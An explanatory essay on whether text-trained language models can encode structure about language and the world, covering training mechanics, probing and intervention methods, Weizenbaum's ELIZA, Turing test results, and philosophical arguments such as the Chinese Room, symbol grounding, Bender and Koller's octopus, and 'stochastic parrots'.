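# Can a language model that only manipulates text encode structure about language and the world?

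## What a language model does with text, and what "encode" means

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built around one, as are agents that write code or search the web. In the first and longest stage of its training, the model learns to predict existing text. No one programs in the rules of grammar or the fact that ice melts. By contrast, ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, replied using rules its programmer had written by hand.

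Everyone agrees that a language model works on text, but people disagree about whether it can still hold structured information about grammar, about which statements follow from others, and about the things the text describes. Some of this disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because "only manipulates text" and "encode" are vague. It is hard to define either term precisely without knowing what happens between input and output.

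### One prediction, step by step

Before a language model processes the unfinished sentence "The ice in the glass had", a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. Common words usually have their own token, and the tokenizer splits rarer ones into pieces. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives the example of "statistical relationship", which might become "stat", "istical" and "relationship". The list for Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta that is small by current standards, has about 128,000 entries, and the list for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B has about 150,000, according to *Structure Over Scale* (2026). The network receives each token's position in its list, so "ice" goes in as an integer, which does not itself indicate that ice is cold.

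The network replaces each integer with a long list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers (*From Associations to Activations*, 2026). The list for "had" starts out the same in every sentence, and each layer then changes it in two steps. The first step, attention, computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion. The second step transforms each token's list on its own. A token's list after a given layer is called its internal state, or its activations, at that layer. If every word in the fragment is one token, the six tokens produce nearly 800,000 numbers across the layers (6 × 32 × 4,096), and an experimenter can record all of them.

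Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, illustrate attention with the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", where the model has to connect "it" with "class". In a model that works from left to right, a state can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The state at "it" cannot reflect "easy", the word that shows what "it" refers to, but the states at "easy" and after it can. A researcher looking for a piece of information inside a model therefore has to choose a position as well as a layer.

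After the last layer, the model turns the state at the final token, here "had", into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one. "Melted" might get 0.7, "been" 0.1 and "Tuesday" almost nothing. To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

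### How prediction becomes training

During training the next token is known, because the text already exists. The training loss, the number that training tries to make small, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

loss = −ln p(true next token)

If the text continues with "melted" and the model gave it a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.36 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The loss is 1.61 nats at a probability of 0.2, 6.91 at 0.001, and zero at 1. It depends only on the probability of the token that appears. "Thawed" would also have made a good sentence, but any probability the model gives it leaves less for "melted". The loss for a longer passage is the average over its tokens. Over a large body of text, a model gets the lowest average loss by matching how often each continuation occurs. If "melted" follows these words three times in ten,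 the best probability for it is 0.3.

An algorithm then works out, for every weight in the network, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If "melted" has a probability of 0.2, the adjustment pushes its score up with a strength of 0.8 and pushes every other token's score down with a strength equal to that token's own probability. The algorithm traces these pushes back through the layers to the weights that produced the scores. Training repeats these steps over a great deal of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training the larger of its two models, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on 33 trillion tokens. No one specifies what the internal states should contain. Training tends to keep whatever helps prediction, which can include both shallow tricks and more orderly structure.

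### Base models and what comes after them

A network that has had only this training is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given. Given the question "What is the capital of Poland?", it may answer, or it may continue with more quiz questions, since a list of questions is also a plausible document. Post-training turns it into a model that answers. Developers first train it on example conversations. The loss is usually the same as before but applies only to the response, as in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). Developers then train the model to earn a high reward. In one common method, which Williams describes, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings serve as the reward. In another, a program checks the answer to determine the reward. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) lists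 unit tests and exact-match checks among the usual programs.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, documented the full training process for a model whose data and code are public. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger version, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The gap is wider in tokens, as *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion for post-training, less than one percent of the pretraining figure. The two stages overlap somewhat, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instructions and worked-out reasoning into the late part of base training. Their "base" model had therefore already been trained on a good deal of text that looks like a conversation with an assistant.

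Base models provide the most direct evidence of what text prediction can produce. If a finished chatbot tracks some fact about the world, the cause might be text prediction, or it might be the months of human judgments and automatic checks used in later training.

### Three claims in one phrase

"It only manipulates text" can be a claim about a model's inputs and outputs. In that sense, it is true of base models of the kind described here, which Williams calls "text-bound". Many current systems can also take in images or operate software, but these abilities are additions to the basic design.

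It can also be a claim about the training target, which is also true of base models. The loss compares a predicted token with an actual token, not with the thing the text describes. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but most people keep writing "Warsaw" for a while. "Warsaw" would then be the wrong answer to a question about Poland's capital but still the right prediction of the next token, and pretraining could not detect the difference.

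The phrase can also mean that nothing inside the model corresponds to anything except text. This much stronger claim does not follow from the facts about input, output and target. A chess program can receive and send moves as text, such as "Nf3", and still keep a board in memory because its programmer put one there. Programmers don't put a board, a map or a grammar into a language model, so the open question is whether training on text can produce anything comparable. Answering it takes arguments or experiments.

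Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, an influential statement of the sceptical view, define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as the relation between forms and something outside language, namely what speakers intend to communicate. They separate this from conventional meaning, which stays constant across all uses of an expression. "The ice in the glass had melted" has the same conventional meaning in a novel and in a complaint to a waiter, but the person complaining may also intend to ask for more ice. Reference is a narrower relation, between a word or phrase and the thing it stands for, such as between "the glass" and one particular glass. A base model receives only form. Some philosophers locate part of meaning in the relations among words, which text does display, so they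 disagree with Bender and Koller about grounding, or what connects symbols to the things they are about. But we can ask what information a model's states carry without settling that disagreement.

### What "encode" can mean

In the weakest sense of the word, a model encodes a feature if someone can read that feature from the model's internal states. Researchers do this with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on those states while the model stays fixed. To test for singular and plural, a researcher runs sentences whose subjects are known to be one or the other through the model and records the state at a chosen layer and position. The researcher then trains the probe on the states from some of the sentences and tests it on the rest. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state and compares it with a threshold.

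Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, connects a probe's success to a measurable quantity of information. Write Z for the feature and h for the internal state. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

which is the uncertainty about Z beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's average loss on new sentences, computed with the same logarithm as the training loss, can never be lower than the remaining uncertainty, apart from sampling error. With half the subjects singular and half plural, the initial uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A probe with an average loss of 0.10 would then show that the states carry at least 0.59 nats about number. It might be more, since a better probe could exist.

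Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews several ways in which probes can mislead. Probes can recover a surprising amount from networks with random weights, because the states still carry traces of the input words. A powerful probe may also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang, whose work Belinkov discusses, checked for this by giving words random labels, which a probe can get right only by memorising them. They then compared the probe's accuracy on the random labels with its accuracy on the real ones. The difference tended to be large for linear probes and small for more complex ones, which is a reason to prefer simpler probes.

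In the stronger sense of "encode", the model also uses the information. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes recovered the statements' truth values almost perfectly from every model. Some of the base models also answered well, but several did not use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected those answers. So a successful probe does not show that a model uses the information, and a model that answers wrongly may still contain it.

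Testing whether a model uses information requires changing an internal state while keeping the text the same, then checking whether the output changes as predicted. Millière and Buckner use verb agreement as an example. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should favour "are" over "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. If erasing the information about grammatical number makes the model lose agreement it previously had, it was relying on that information. Researchers can also add to the state to push it towards "singular" and see whether the model then favours "is", or replace the state with one from a different sentence.

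Interventions have their own weakness, since the same internal values carry information about many things at once. Harding considers "The man with the children [blank] at us", where the missing verb should be "waves" and not "wave". If an intervention erases information about grammatical number, the two forms should become about equally likely. But the same thing could happen if the erasure damaged the model's information about which noun is the subject, and then the result would be weak evidence about number. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) therefore scores interventions on completeness, how thoroughly they change the feature in question, and on selectivity, how far they spare other features. Interventions are still more precise than probes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied both methods to one network, and the interventions picked out only a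 few locations where the information affected the output, discriminating far better than the probes did.

Errors offer a further check. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe finds "plural" in the state, and changing the state to "singular" corrects the verb, then the state held the wrong number and the model used it to choose the verb. Millière and Buckner treat this as evidence, though not proof, that the state misrepresented the sentence.

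In the strongest sense of "encode", a model encodes a domain if the relations among its internal states match the relations among the things in the domain. Williams gives an example from the brains of rats, where certain cells are each active in one place. Cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected, so the pattern of connections matches the layout of the surroundings, and several theories of navigation hold that the animal uses this pattern to find short routes. A match proves little by itself, because with enough freedom in how things are paired, one can find matches almost anywhere. In Williams's deliberately absurd example, the activity in a frog's brain happens to match the distances among asteroids in another galaxy. Millière and Buckner's minimal definition of a world model therefore also requires that the system's success at its task depend on the match.

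Even then it may be unclear what the states correspond to. People use the words for similar colours in similar sentences, and the training loss directly rewards a model for capturing this pattern. If a model's states for "turquoise" and "navy" are arranged as the colours are, the arrangement may come from word use, and the match with the colours may be a by-product. Williams regards this as the main rival explanation for any correspondence between a text-trained model and the world, and a probe that recovers the arrangement cannot rule it out.

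## ELIZA: how a chatbot of hand-written rules works

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the early 1960s and described it in 1966 in *ELIZA A Computer Program For the Study of Natural Language Communication*. Like a base model, ELIZA took in text and put out text. The user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a computer, and the program typed a reply. But Weizenbaum printed the full set of rules for ELIZA's best-known role, a psychotherapist, so anyone can trace a reply to the rule that produced it. He wrote the paper partly to stop readers marvelling at the program.

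ELIZA consists of a general program that searches text for patterns and rearranges it, and a script that lists keywords with rules attached to each. The script is a separate file, so the same program can work in any language for which someone writes a script. By 1966 there were scripts in English, Welsh and German. The psychotherapist script became known as DOCTOR.

### From keyword to reply

Suppose the user types "It seems that you hate me". The program scans the sentence from left to right, looks up each word in its dictionary of keywords, and finds "you". It then tries the decomposition rules for that keyword, which are templates for splitting up a sentence. One of Weizenbaum's examples is

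(0 YOU 0 ME)

where each 0 stands for any number of words. The template fits, and it splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". Attached to it is a reassembly rule:

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

The 3 stands for the third piece of the sentence, so the program prints "What makes you think I hate you". If the user had typed only "It seems that you hate", the template would not have matched because the sentence has no "me", and the program would have tried the next template for "you". The last template under a keyword usually fits any sentence that contains that keyword.

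The printed script works slightly differently, because the program swaps pronouns during the scan. "It seems that you hate me" becomes "It seems that I hate you", which matches the template (0 I 0 YOU). This template has several reassembly rules. The program uses them in turn, keeping its place with a counter, so a user who repeats a sentence gets a different reply.

Many sentences contain more than one keyword, so Weizenbaum gave some keywords a rank. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. If the program used the first one it came to, it might reply "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum thought that people who say "everybody", "always" or "nobody" usually have a particular person or event in mind, so he ranked "everybody" above "I", and the program can reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". This guess is often right, but the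 program applies it to every sentence, so "Everybody needs oxygen" would get the same kind of reply. The word "computer" has a rank of 50, far above "my" at 2, so "My mother bought a computer" leads to a question about computers.

If a sentence has no keyword, the program usually prints a stock remark such as "Please go on". Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program makes an extra reply from that sentence and stores it. It prints the oldest stored reply when a later sentence has no keyword and an internal counter is in the right state.

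### What the rules respond to

If the user types "It seems that you frimble me", the program prints "What makes you think I frimble you". It handles "frimble" as it handles "hate", by copying the word into its reply. Nothing in the program connects hating with anger or distinguishes it from loving. Weizenbaum makes the same point with a rule that turns "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH means. He compares the program to a foreigner who has understood only the words "I am" and wants to seem sympathetic.

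Only the words in the script affect how ELIZA chooses a reply, and there are few of them. The largest dictionary anyone had tried by 1966 had about 50 keywords. Some rules also contain short lists of other words. One list has "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" and "sick", and leads to replies such as "I am sorry to hear you are depressed". Another has "happy", "elated", "glad" and "better", and leads to "How have I helped you to be happy". ELIZA distinguishes good moods from bad ones because Weizenbaum typed in these two lists. "Miserable" is on neither list, so the program treats it like any unknown word. The template for good moods also allows any words between "are" and "happy", so by the printed rules, a user who types "I am not happy" can get the reply "How have I helped you to be happy".

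Weizenbaum wrote that the script was, loosely speaking, a model of certain aspects of the world, and he gave the rule for "everybody" as an example. But the script contains only a small part of what he knew about people, and the program can apply this information but cannot extend it.

### One line that depends on an earlier one

The 1966 paper includes a conversation in which the user types fifteen lines. The user complains about men, mentions a boyfriend, admits to being depressed and then talks about their mother and father. The program's replies seem to follow this story. After "My mother takes care of me", it asks "Who else in your family takes care of you", and when the user answers "My father", it prints "Your father".

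In a second paper the following year, *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum wrote that the apparent continuity of this conversation is an illusion, except in the final reply. Every other reply depends only on the line just before it and on counters that vary the wording. The program printed "Your father" because the user had typed "My father", and it kept no record of having asked a question.

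The user's last line is the single word "Bullies", which is not a keyword. The program replies with a question about whether that has anything to do with "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". It had made this remark from the user's third line, the first in which "my" was the highest-ranking keyword, and stored it. It prints the remark here because it is the oldest one in the store. Any other line without a keyword would have produced the same reply, even though the reply seems to draw a shrewd connection between bullies and the boyfriend.

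ELIZA's role as a psychotherapist helped hide how little the program contained. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and a psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum chose the role because it made ignorance look normal, so he did not have to store facts about boats or anything else. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum wanted a tool for studying how people interpret and misinterpret what they read in a conversation with a machine, and that he never set out to build a chatbot.

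### The original program, running again

For decades, most people who used ELIZA were using someone else's version of Weizenbaum's program. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the company BBN, wrote one in the language Lisp that spread through universities over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. A magazine printed another version in BASIC in 1977, and hobbyists typed it into their home computers. The original code remained out of public view until 2021, when Shrager and an MIT archivist, Myles Crowley, found a printout among Weizenbaum's papers.

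Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, transcribed most of the code by hand, wrote substitutes for a few missing functions, and ran it on software that imitates an IBM 7094, the computer Weizenbaum had used. It first worked in December 2024. Using a corrected copy of the 1966 script, the team reproduced the published conversation except in two places. The program printed garbage in response to "I'm", and it printed "= DIT" in place of one reply. Both faults came from features that the 1966 paper describes but this version of the code lacks. The restoration is good evidence that the published conversation came only from rules of the kind Weizenbaum described.

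The restored program turned out to have a teaching mode, which the 1966 paper barely mentions, that lets a user add and change rules during a conversation. It also crashes if the user types a number. The team's test sessions show how little grammar the program has. When the user typed "your foot itches", it replied "Why are you concerned over my foot itches". The rule makes sense if only a noun follows "your", as in "your foot", but the program can't tell a noun from the rest of a sentence. After the team taught it a rule for greetings, it answered "hi there you fun program you" with "Hello from there I fun program I", because it had swapped the pronouns as usual.

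### Extending the rules by hand

Weizenbaum could give ELIZA more information by writing more into the script. He could tag "mother", "father" and "brother" as members of a class called FAMILY, for example, and then write a template that fits any of them:

(0 MY (/FAMILY) DRINKS 0)

As Weizenbaum pointed out in 1967, a sentence that fits this template is very likely about a relative who drinks. He also let a rule set up a "subcontext", which changes how the program treats the next line. In one conversation, the program asks "Is that the real reason", and the user answers "Maybe". The program treats this as a no and asks for a better reason. A few lines later, it suggests a psychological cause for a headache, and the user again answers "Maybe". This time the program treats the word as a yes. So a program with hand-written rules can respond to the same word differently in different contexts,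 if someone has anticipated each context.

Weizenbaum then replaced ELIZA with a more capable program of the same name, which could store facts and do calculations. In his example, the user types in some formulas and says that the radius of a ball is 10. When the user asks for the ball's area, the program checks with the user that a ball is a sphere, then answers 1256.6359. When the user asks for the diameter, it answers 20 without checking again, because it has stored the fact that a ball is a sphere. The earlier program could repeat what the user said about a boyfriend, but could not use that information to work out later answers.

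Weizenbaum gave two answers to whether any of these programs understood what people typed. In 1966, he wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they are told, and that keeping a conversation going is not enough. ELIZA fails this test because it discards almost everything the user types. In 1967, he argued that complete understanding is impossible even between people, because no two people have had the same life. People understand one another well enough for some purpose, and he thought we should judge machines the same way. By that standard, he was willing to say that the program that calculated the ball's area had understood what the user told it. The two answers are fairly consistent, since calculating an area from a radius is a way of drawing a conclusion. But the second ties understanding to a particular task, which makes it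 something an experiment can address.

### SHRDLU and its table of blocks

Between 1968 and 1970, Terry Winograd, also at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that held a very different kind of typed conversation. The conversations were about a robot arm above a table of coloured toy blocks. The table and the arm existed only inside the computer, though a screen displayed them, according to *SHRDLU the Robot*, a college course page. According to Winograd's *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971), the program analysed the full grammar of each sentence. It combined that analysis with the earlier conversation and information about the blocks to decide what the sentence meant. It could carry out commands, answer questions, remember and discuss its own actions, and ask for clarification.

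Suppose a user asks each program whether the red block is on the table. The question contains none of the keywords in the DOCTOR script, so ELIZA might print "Please go on" wherever the block is. SHRDLU can check its record of the blocks, so its answer changes if the arm moves the block onto or off the table. Both programs take in text and return text, but SHRDLU's answers depend on that record, which is a simple world model.

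SHRDLU's programmer built the model into the program, just as a chess programmer builds in the board. The model covered only the blocks, and it was still unclear how anyone could write down enough about the rest of the world.

### The ELIZA effect

Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign of how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding. This is only one anecdote, and she may not have wanted her employer to read what she was typing. But Weizenbaum also reported in 1966 that some users were very hard to convince that they were not talking to a person. The tendency to attribute human qualities to even very simple programs is now called the "ELIZA effect".

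The effect makes it hard to judge a language model by talking to it. If people readily see understanding in ELIZA, their impression that a newer system understands them may be weak evidence that it does. To measure this, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen included ELIZA in a series of Turing tests. In a Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and tries to work out whether it is a human or a machine. If judges often mistook ELIZA for a human, that would suggest they were too easy to fool.

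*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) analysed 4,730 conversations of up to five minutes from an online test that anyone could take. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) recruited 500 people and randomly assigned the judges among them to a human, ELIZA or one of two language models. In both tests, each judge talked to one partner at a time. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), the judge talked to a human and a machine at the same time and had to say which was the human, as in Turing's original design. That test had nearly 500 participants, and its figures come from UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The table shows how often judges took each partner for the human.

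| Test | ELIZA | Language models | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, one partner, open to the public | 22% | GPT-3.5: 20% with its best prompt; GPT-4: 6% to 50%, depending on the prompt | 66% |
| 2024, one partner, random assignment | 22% | GPT-3.5: 50%; GPT-4: 54% | 67% |
| 2026, human and machine side by side | 23% | GPT-4o: 21%; Llama 3.1 405B: 38%, or 56% with a persona; GPT-4.5: 36%, or 73% with a persona | The remainder in each pairing |

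A persona here is a set of instructions to play a particular kind of person. In the 2024 test, for instance, researchers prompted the models to be concise, use slang and make some spelling mistakes.

Judges usually recognised ELIZA as a machine, and *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) found that people who only read the conversations afterwards usually did too. In the 2024 test, judges who identified ELIZA mostly pointed to its unnatural replies and its failure to take account of context, both of which result from how it works. The remaining 22% is not a clean measure of the ELIZA effect, however. Some judges in 2023 decided that ELIZA was human because it seemed "too bad" to be a current AI system. It also said little that could be wrong and lacked the wordy helpfulness that people had learned to expect from chatbots.

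The results are much less informative about what is inside a system. In the 2026 test, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a set of rules from 1966, although GPT-4o can answer questions on a huge range of subjects and ELIZA cannot answer any. GPT-4.5's rate doubled when it was given a persona, with no change to its weights. Judges were mostly responding to style. When they explained their verdicts in 2024, 43% of their reasons concerned features such as spelling and tone, and only 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning. A system can therefore fail a Turing test despite holding a great deal of information about the world, and a system that passes may do so largely because of its style.

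### Where a language model would have to differ

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's keywords, ranks, templates and lists of moods himself. No one writes such rules for a language model, so if the internal states of a base model distinguish nouns from verbs, or good moods from bad ones, the distinction came from training on text. Researchers have to find such distinctions by experiment because there is no script to look them up in.

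ELIZA and language models also differ in how much context they can use. ELIZA works on one phrase at a time, with some counters and a few stored remarks. Attention gives a language model access to all the earlier tokens in the input, so it could keep track of who said what, or where an object is after someone has moved it. A given model may not do this, and could respond mainly to the last few words even when it has a thousand available.

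The hardest difference to establish between ELIZA and a language model is in how they handle the meanings of words. ELIZA copies "hate" and "frimble" in the same way, whereas a language model turns them into different lists of numbers, which affect every later step. Different numbers alone are weak evidence that a model encodes meaning, because ELIZA also converts each word into a number to look it up, and the number for "always", 14, has nothing to do with what the word means. Stronger evidence would be that the model's numbers differ in ways that reflect the words' meanings and that its output changes accordingly. For example, a model should make "the mountains" more likely after "She hates the sea, so for her holiday she chose" than after the same words with "loves" in place of "hates". ELIZA could do that only if someone had written a rule for it.

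## Arguments that text alone cannot carry meaning, and the replies

Nothing in ELIZA's script concerns what a boyfriend is. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that a computer would understand nothing even if it followed far better rules and no one could tell its replies from a person's. Others have since aimed similar arguments at language models. Some of these arguments concern understanding and others concern whether a machine's words refer to anything, but few directly address whether its internal states carry structure.

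### The room and the dictionary

Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room full of rule books. People outside pass him questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes back other characters, which the people outside take for the answers of a native speaker. The argument, known as the Chinese Room, runs:

1. The man does everything that a computer does when it runs a program for answering questions in Chinese.
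2. The man does not understand Chinese.
3. So running such a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one component, like a computer's processor. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, books and notes, and the man's ignorance is no evidence either way. Searle answered that the man could memorise the books and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that he would have two sets of abilities in one brain, with no knowledge shared between them. For example, he could answer a question about horses in Chinese without being able to tell you in English that it was about horses. It is hard to see what would settle this, partly because Searle doesn't explain what he means by "understanding",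 as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023).

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked what could make the symbols inside a program mean something in their own right, and not only to the people who read them. He called this narrower question the symbol grounding problem. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. The learner looks up one string of characters and finds only more characters to look up, without end. The argument has two premises: the dictionary relates symbols only to other symbols, and a word such as "horse" gets its meaning at least partly from a connection to horses. If both are true, the dictionary can't supply the meaning.

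Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he thought the symbol grounding problem could be solved. Programmers could connect the symbols to sensory images of objects and to the features that distinguish one kind of object from another, and he expected neural networks to be good at learning these connections. A language model is a neural network, but it has no senses. It represents words as vectors, or lists of numbers, which are less arbitrary than symbols because training gives similar vectors to words with similar uses. But relating vectors only to other vectors still seems to leave them unconnected to the world, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call the vector grounding problem.

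Adding a camera to a language model would not obviously give its states meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of millions of such recordings. Its states for "football" would have rich links to the sight of a pitch and the movements of kicking. But the network receives only recordings, as a language model receives only text, and in both cases people had the contact with footballs. The two networks differ in how much information about the world their data carry, which is a matter of degree. A sceptic could accept this and conclude that neither network's states are about anything, but that objection would no longer be specific to text.

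### The octopus

Bender and Koller's 2020 version of the argument is about language models specifically. In it, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on neighbouring islands and message each other through an undersea telegraph cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't visit or see the islands, so it has only the signals. Over time it learns to predict very accurately how B will answer A, and it notices that certain words turn up in similar contexts and can often replace one another. But if someone put a coconut and a mango in front of it, it couldn't tell which was the coconut.

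The lonely octopus cuts the cable and answers A, posing as B. It handles small talk well, because those replies mostly just have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. The octopus has seen "coconut" and "rope" in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", and B often answered messages about nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends the same reply. A may well be satisfied, because she assumes the sender meant something by it.

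The octopus fails when a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon. To answer, the octopus would have to work out what someone can do to a bear with sticks, but it can't connect either word with anything. Bender and Koller write that A would discover the deception at this point if she survived long enough to notice. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it a similar plea.

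Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, namely what speakers intend to communicate.
2. The octopus, like a language model, learns only from expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not provide enough information to learn this relation.
4. So neither the octopus nor a language model can learn meaning.

The first premise is a definition, and the second is true of base models trained only on text. The conclusion depends on the third, which the story supports mainly through our intuition that the octopus would be stuck. Bender and Koller also argue that listening for longer wouldn't help, because people keep having new things to say about a changing world, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But this assumes that without meaning it could only memorise. An octopus that had worked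 out some general regularities about ropes, sticks and bears from the messages could answer requests it had never seen.

They also cite research on children. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it, and toddlers learn a word when an adult is attending to the same object as they are, but not when a speaker hidden behind a screen says it. This is good evidence that children need interaction, but weaker evidence about text, because the children watching television had pictures as well as words to learn from and still didn't learn.

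The story also included a prediction about behaviour, which later evidence has weakened. In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière noted that language models often gave plausible answers to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. Many of those models had also had post-training, so their answers don't by themselves refute the third premise, but they do undermine the idea that a lack of grounding must show up in answers to such questions.

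Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore consider a version in which A never notices any difference, and the messages still seem to mean nothing in themselves. No test of behaviour could count against that version, so it rests only on intuition. Bender's recent writing is closer to this version. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) argue that even flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence would not make a system intelligent. Downes, in *You Are Not a Parrot*, objects that such arguments are circular. If human thought also takes place in a neural network, he argues, it is also statistical, so no one can take for granted that statistics excludes meaning. This objection has more force against the version in which A never notices than against the original, which makes a prediction.

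A second thought experiment from 2020 replaces English with the programming language Java. Developers train a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without showing it what any program does when it runs, and then ask it to run one. Bender and Koller thought this was impossible, because a program's meaning is how it turns inputs into outputs, which the code alone doesn't include. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify the output a piece of code should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller agreed that a model could learn from these if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, but counted this as partial grounding.

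Java is a special case because a program's inputs and outputs can be written down. A collection of code can therefore contain samples of what Bender and Koller call meaning, and theorists have since worked out when such samples are enough. English text can only describe coconuts, so the main question is whether descriptions written by people who have handled coconuts carry enough information about them.

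### Stochastic parrots

In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell gave the sceptical view its most famous name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Most of the paper is about other topics, which Bender (2025) lists as the environmental impact and financial cost of ever larger models, poorly documented training data full of dominant and harmful viewpoints, and how synthetic text can mislead people. According to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, Bender told *IEEE Spectrum* in an interview that she had meant the phrase to describe language models, not all AI, and had not intended it as an insult.

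"Stochastic" means governed by chance, which is literally true of a program that picks each token according to probabilities. The rest of the definition, which Hidde quotes in *artificial nor intelligent*, is more contentious. According to it, a language model haphazardly stitches together sequences of words it has observed, using information about how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning". The paper adds that readers see meaning in the result because they bring their own knowledge of language to it. The argument has two premises: the model uses only information about how words combine, and this information does not include what the words mean. It concludes that any meaning comes from the reader.

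If "stitching together" means copying, the first premise is false. Language models memorise some passages word for word, but they also write text that appears nowhere in their training data, and their capacity to memorise is limited, as Millière and Buckner report. If the phrase means only that models learn from how words combine, the premise is true but leaves open what they compute from that information. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because developers trained a system to predict tokens, it can do nothing else.

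David Manheim, in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, finds several arguments behind the phrase "stochastic parrot". Someone who uses it may mean that language models lack the right kind of internal process, that this kind of training can't produce real understanding, or that language requires taking part in a society. People who use the phrase can therefore seem to agree while believing different things. Experimenters can look for an internal process, but no experiment on a model's states would settle whether language requires taking part in a society.

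A sceptic can also reject the phrase. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, distinguishes "co-text", the text around a word, from the wider context of people's lives. Language models have only co-text, so in his view they do not understand meaning. But he denies that they merely parrot, because the patterns they learn come from people using language in context, and those patterns can make up for much of the missing context. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, keeps the phrase and extends it to agents that write and run code, while granting that these agents have improved a great deal. He thinks the description can still apply after such improvements, so it is evidently not a prediction about what the systems will fail to do.

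### Meaning as a place in a network

Several philosophers and scientists accept that a base model receives only text but deny that this makes its words meaningless. Piantadosi and Hill argued in 2022 that the sceptics rely too heavily on reference. The phrase "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though no such machine exists for it to refer to. In their view, the phrase gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. For example, such a machine would run for ever without fuel, and would therefore break the laws of physics. People use these roles when they write, so text contains plenty of evidence from which a model could learn them.

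The computer scientist Christopher Manning made a similar argument about the word "shehnai", the name of a wind instrument. Someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai, but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, has learned part of what the word means. Durt objects that this person already understands "Indian" and "oboe". For a reader who understood none of the words, the definition would only connect one meaningless word to others, as in Harnad's dictionary. The appeal to roles works best for words that don't stand for things. The meaning of "and" may be only a matter of which statements follow from which, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model could presumably learn this from text.

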